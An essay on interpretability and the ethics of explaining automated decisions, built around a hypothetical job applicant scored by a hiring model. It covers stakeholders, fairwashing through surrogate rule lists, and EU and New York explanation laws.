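$u$ hardly changes while it is tiny, then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Doubling $s$ makes the rise come in roughly half the time. Larger networks of this kind learn the strong patterns in their data before the weak ones, with a pause and then a jump for each, although pauses and jumps aren't written into the training rule.

Many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents concepts as directions in its activity. Simon and colleagues would like such assumptions to follow eventually from a theory of training. Such a theory might also predict which circuits training tends to produce, which would give researchers a reason to rule out some of the thousands that pass the same tests. At present they rule out candidates mostly for convenience. If the theory also predicted when two models will develop the same mechanism, an auditor would know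 when a finding about one applies to the other.

Simon and colleagues expect the two fields to help each other, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. But physics is a long way from explaining what is wrong with a patient, and learning mechanics is similarly far from explaining what a particular model is doing. The results Simon and colleagues collect mostly describe averages over a whole network. For example, we can't use a law that predicts a model's error from its size to find out whether the model uses an applicant's sex.

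The theory and the best mechanistic work also currently apply to different networks. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. Those small cases include most of the networks that anyone can claim to understand in detail. The study of modular addition by He and colleagues is a partial exception, because it explains both how the trained network adds and how training selects the frequencies it uses.

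## What values are built into a claim to have explained a model?

Realists and pragmatists disagree about how closely an explanation has to match a network. Both still have to decide whom the explanation is for and what it should help that person do, and they can't decide that just by learning more about the network.

Suppose an accountant called Leila applies for a job. The employer uses a model to score applications from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone who scores below 60. Leila scores 54. She would have scored 61 with an advanced certificate, or 62 without an 18-month gap in her employment, when she was looking after a baby. The employer can truthfully offer either fact as the explanation. She could earn the certificate before she applies again, whereas the gap gives her grounds for a complaint.

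*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations into developers; operators, who use a model's output to make decisions; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, whom the decisions affect. In Leila's case, these groups would ask different questions.

| Person | Question | What would help | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Was this a mistake, and what can I do? | What lowered her score, and by how much | How the model treats everyone else |
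| The employer's recruiter | Should I overrule this score? | Signs that the model has misread this application | Whether the scoring rule is fair |
| Auditor | Does the model disadvantage some groups? | Rejection rates, and scores for applications that differ in one detail | Why Leila in particular lost |
| Developer | What produces the penalty for gaps, and how can I remove it? | The mechanism inside the model | Whether the penalty is justified |

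Dhar and colleagues rate subjects low in both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. That may be true of most hospital patients, but Leila probably knows more about accounting than the recruiter or the developer. She may be the most likely to notice that the model has misread her experience, so a short, simple explanation could waste what she knows.

Someone also has to choose which behaviour to explain. A researcher can explain why the model gave Leila a score of 54. But she lost partly because the employer set the threshold at 60, and studying the model won't reveal why the employer chose that threshold.

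Someone must also decide which inputs the explanation may mention. The employer might leave out the gap because Leila can't change her past, much as John-Mathews's counterfactual left out sex. Leaving it out seems considerate, but it also protects the employer.

Finally, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Suppose advice about the certificate is right for 90% of the people who receive it. If 200 rejected applicants follow the advice, 20 will pay for a course that will not get them past the threshold. The employer, who chose the tolerance, loses nothing when the advice is wrong. A developer who gets a wrong explanation loses some time, and can usually discover the mistake by running the model again.

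### Could something else do the job?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability for a further purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal hides other ways to achieve that purpose. An auditor can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, and developers can often reduce it without knowing how the model works.

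Krishnan's argument is convincing for the auditor, who needs the applicants' scores, employment histories and sex, but not a circuit, to find out whether the penalty for gaps falls mainly on women. It is less convincing for Leila, because the employer could invite men and women at the same rate even if the model had misread her application.

Others argue that a good track record can justify using a model nobody understands. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why, and that choosing a more explainable but less accurate system can harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma also accept opaque models if they are reliable, but they don't think a good test score is enough to show that a model is reliable. On their view, a model that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable even if it did well on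 a test, because experts have no reason to think that face shape indicates criminality.

A model's track record is harder to establish in hiring than in medicine. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, contrasts a model that classifies moles, whose results doctors can check with a biopsy, with one that picks the best job candidate. Even if the new employee does well, the model may have rejected someone better. An employer that hires ten people out of 1,000 applicants will not learn how the other 990 would have performed. It could partly fix this by interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants, but that costs money, and the applicants can't make the employer do it.

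Lazar suggests in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people accept unexplained treatments because trials can measure whether they work, because they have reason to trust their doctors, and because doctors and patients want the same thing. Leila can't count on any of these. The employer wants to fill the job cheaply, while she wants a fair hearing.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026, *Minds and Machines*) challenges the argument from accuracy on its own terms. In high-risk settings a person normally makes the final decision, so the relevant accuracy is that of the person and the model together. In one study the paper cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from a model. Recruiters whose model was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose model was right 75% of the time.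 They also spent less time on the task, which suggests that they had stopped checking the model's answers.

The study is good evidence that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, but it didn't test whether explanations would have kept the recruiters alert. Buijsman's evidence that they would comes partly from an experiment with reasoning puzzles, in which people relied less on a chatbot if it explained its answers. This is helpful, but an explanation can make an answer easier to check without showing how the chatbot reached it. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most studies. He replies that these methods didn't help people predict the model's output either, so the studies show little about the effects of real understanding. He may be right, but then the case for requiring explanations rests on methods that mostly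 don't exist yet.

He doesn't conclude that people should stop using opaque models in high-risk settings. He thinks it is the decision that needs an explanation, and that people can arrange their work so they can explain it without explaining the model. One health insurer uses a model to pay out claims that score highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the model. Anyone whose claim fails can then get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

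Hiring is harder to arrange this way because applicants compete, whereas an insurer can pay one valid claim without rejecting another. Suppose an employer has 50 interview places and lets the model fill 40, leaving Leila to compete for the last ten. A recruiter could honestly explain why ten others were stronger, and Leila would never learn that the gap had kept her out of the first 40.

### What does the employer owe the applicant?

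In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanation because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. used to identify poorly performing teachers. Some of them lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to explain why.

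An interest supports a right only if it is important, widespread and under threat, the proposed right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden of protecting it is tolerable. Vredenburgh applies the argument to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, which can include private ones. She thinks such institutions owe people an account of the rules they apply, including the rules' effects and justification. Independent experts would give people free help in understanding the effects on the population as a whole.

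By this standard, telling Leila only about the certificate would help her plan but wouldn't help her challenge the decision. She would also need to know that the model deducts points for gaps in employment, and why the employer thinks gaps matter.

Cordasco and Véliz object that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions less accurate when people can't fix the criteria in advance and have to discover them as they go, as is often the case in hiring. A recruiter who had to publish a complete checklist beforehand might miss an excellent accountant with an unusual background. Cordasco and Véliz think employers may still owe detailed explanations for other reasons, including legality, fairness and trust. *No right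 to an explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

The objection is strongest against a demand for the complete reasoning behind a judgement. It is weaker against telling Leila about the 8 points, because the employer can disclose that penalty without a full theory of what makes a good accountant.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, has a different worry about self-advocacy. A counterfactual helps people get what they want, but it also gives the decision-maker power over them. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. They would have almost no choice but to obey, even if the instructions made no sense to them. Each parent who complied would also make the algorithm look more accurate, which would make it harder to reform. Pamuk is writing about governments, but the same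 could happen to Leila on a smaller scale. If thousands of accountants take the course because the model rewards it, the certificate will become normal, whether or not the course makes anyone better at accounting.

Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system to the public, by standards set through politics. Binns (2017) similarly wants decision-makers to justify automated decisions through "public reason", the idea in political philosophy that people in power should give reasons other citizens could accept.

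Lazar develops the political argument furthest. Automated systems give some people power over many others, and he thinks good results alone don't make that power acceptable. The people who hold it must use it in the right way (legitimacy) and have the right to use it (authority). Both depend on publicity, meaning that the community can find out whether the powerful meet these standards. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, neither of you can show that the order has authority, so the town has failed to give it any.

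On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they turned down. The community would need to know which rules a system applies, what data it relies on, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who is responsible. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system demanded money from people on benefits using an income-averaging method that had no legal basis. Explaining the rule exposed the problem without anyone having to trace a neural network.

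Lazar's argument would help Leila most if she had applied for a government job. He holds private companies to much the same standards as public bodies when they do work that the state might otherwise do, such as enforcing copyright online. Other companies, in his view, merely act with the community's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but the full procedural standards may not apply to them. An ordinary accounting firm seems to belong in this second group.

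### A good reason and the real reason

Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

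Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are said to give the first kind of reason but give at most the second. LIME, for example, would fit a set of weights under which Leila also fails, but the model may not have used those weights. The fitting procedure also doesn't test whether they would be good grounds for rejecting someone.

They therefore propose that people stop asking for the system's real reasons and ask for a justification instead. An American appeals court usually reviews the reasons in a judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what the judge was thinking. Similarly, they argue, people can trust a reliable model whose results someone can justify morally, even if nobody can explain the model.

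This would let Leila's employer off too easily. The employer could say that the job requires the certificate, which might be a good reason to reject her, even though the gap counted most against her in the model. Babic and colleagues concede that a court would care about the real cause of a ruling if someone had bribed the judge. Discrimination looks like another such exception, because whether an employer has discriminated often depends on the actual reason for the decision. Lazar argues more generally that a justification shows whether a decision was good, but not how the decision-maker reached it or whether they had the right to make it.

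Some defenders of post-hoc methods think the methods can do better than this. In a debate about AI in science, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued that these methods don't provide reasons that other researchers can use to check a result. Peters (2024) replied in *Living with Uncertainty* that researchers can test an explanation, for instance by hiding the inputs it highlights and seeing whether the model gets worse. Some uncertainty remains, but scientists can't be certain what caused their own judgements either.

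Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value at all. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else can read, and says that nobody can tell whether it is accurate. A model might also use a combination of inputs that stands in for race or sex but that people have no word for.

The translation comparison isn't quite right. If someone translates a foreign phrase as "close the window", you can say the phrase to a native speaker and see what happens. The auditor can likewise remove the gap from Leila's application, run the model again and see whether her score rises by 8. Robbins's point about the combinations nobody has thought of is stronger. A test of the gap can confirm one suspicion, but it can't show that nothing else in the application was standing in for Leila's sex.

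### Choosing a flattering explanation

John-Mathews argued that a company can unintentionally end up with an explanation that hides wrongdoing. Fairwashing is the deliberate version, and Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed how to automate it in *Fairwashing* (2019).

Their method, LaundryML, searches for a surrogate model in the form of a short list of if-then rules. It prefers lists with a low value of

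$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda\cdot\text{length},$$

where disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the real model give different results. An honest search would set $\beta$ to zero. Raising $\beta$ makes the search favour rules that look fair, even if they match the model slightly less well. The method can produce one list for the whole model. It can also look for a list tailored to one person, which gives that person the same result as the model but treats similar people more fairly than the model does.

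Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on models that predicted income and reoffending. They found rule lists that agreed closely with the unfair models but were considerably less unfair. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that such lists could also rationalise later decisions, including ones the search had not used, and that a list made for one model could work for another.

High agreement offers little protection. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to Leila's employer, and the model invites 200 of the men (40%) and 125 of the women (25%). A surrogate could copy every decision except for 75 of the rejected women, whom it would invite. It would then invite 40% of each group and appear fair, while agreeing with the model on 925 of the 1,000 applications, or 92.5%. The other 75 applications would all be from women whom an investigation ought to find.

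A different surrogate with the same 92.5% agreement could reject 75 of the women the model invited, and so make the gap look twice as large. The 2021 study suggests measuring how unfair the high-agreement surrogates are, and treating a wide range as a warning. In this example the range would run from no gap to 30 points. It would be easier to ignore the surrogates and compare 40% with 25%, which is Krishnan's point again, but an auditor can do that only if the employer hands over the real decisions.

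### What the law requires

A law that requires an explanation has to set some standard for it, which settles some of these choices for everyone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes lawyers' disagreement over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

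A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

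The words "actually applied" favour Lazar over Babic and colleagues, since an employer couldn't meet that requirement by giving a good reason that had played no part in the result. But the Court's suggestion about different data leaves open which differences a company must mention, so Leila's employer might argue that mentioning the certificate was enough.

This right covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically rejecting applicants who score below 60 would probably qualify. It might not if a recruiter properly reviewed each application, although the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it.

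Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For Leila, those elements could include the threshold of 60, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

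Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until as late as December 2027 for systems used in hiring. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, but the article depends on that classification, so anyone relying on it would need to check both dates in the current consolidated text.

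New York City chose a standard closer to Krishnan's. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't give a rejected applicant a right to an explanation of her own score. In New York, Leila could look up how often the tool selected women, but the employer wouldn't have to tell her about the 8 points.
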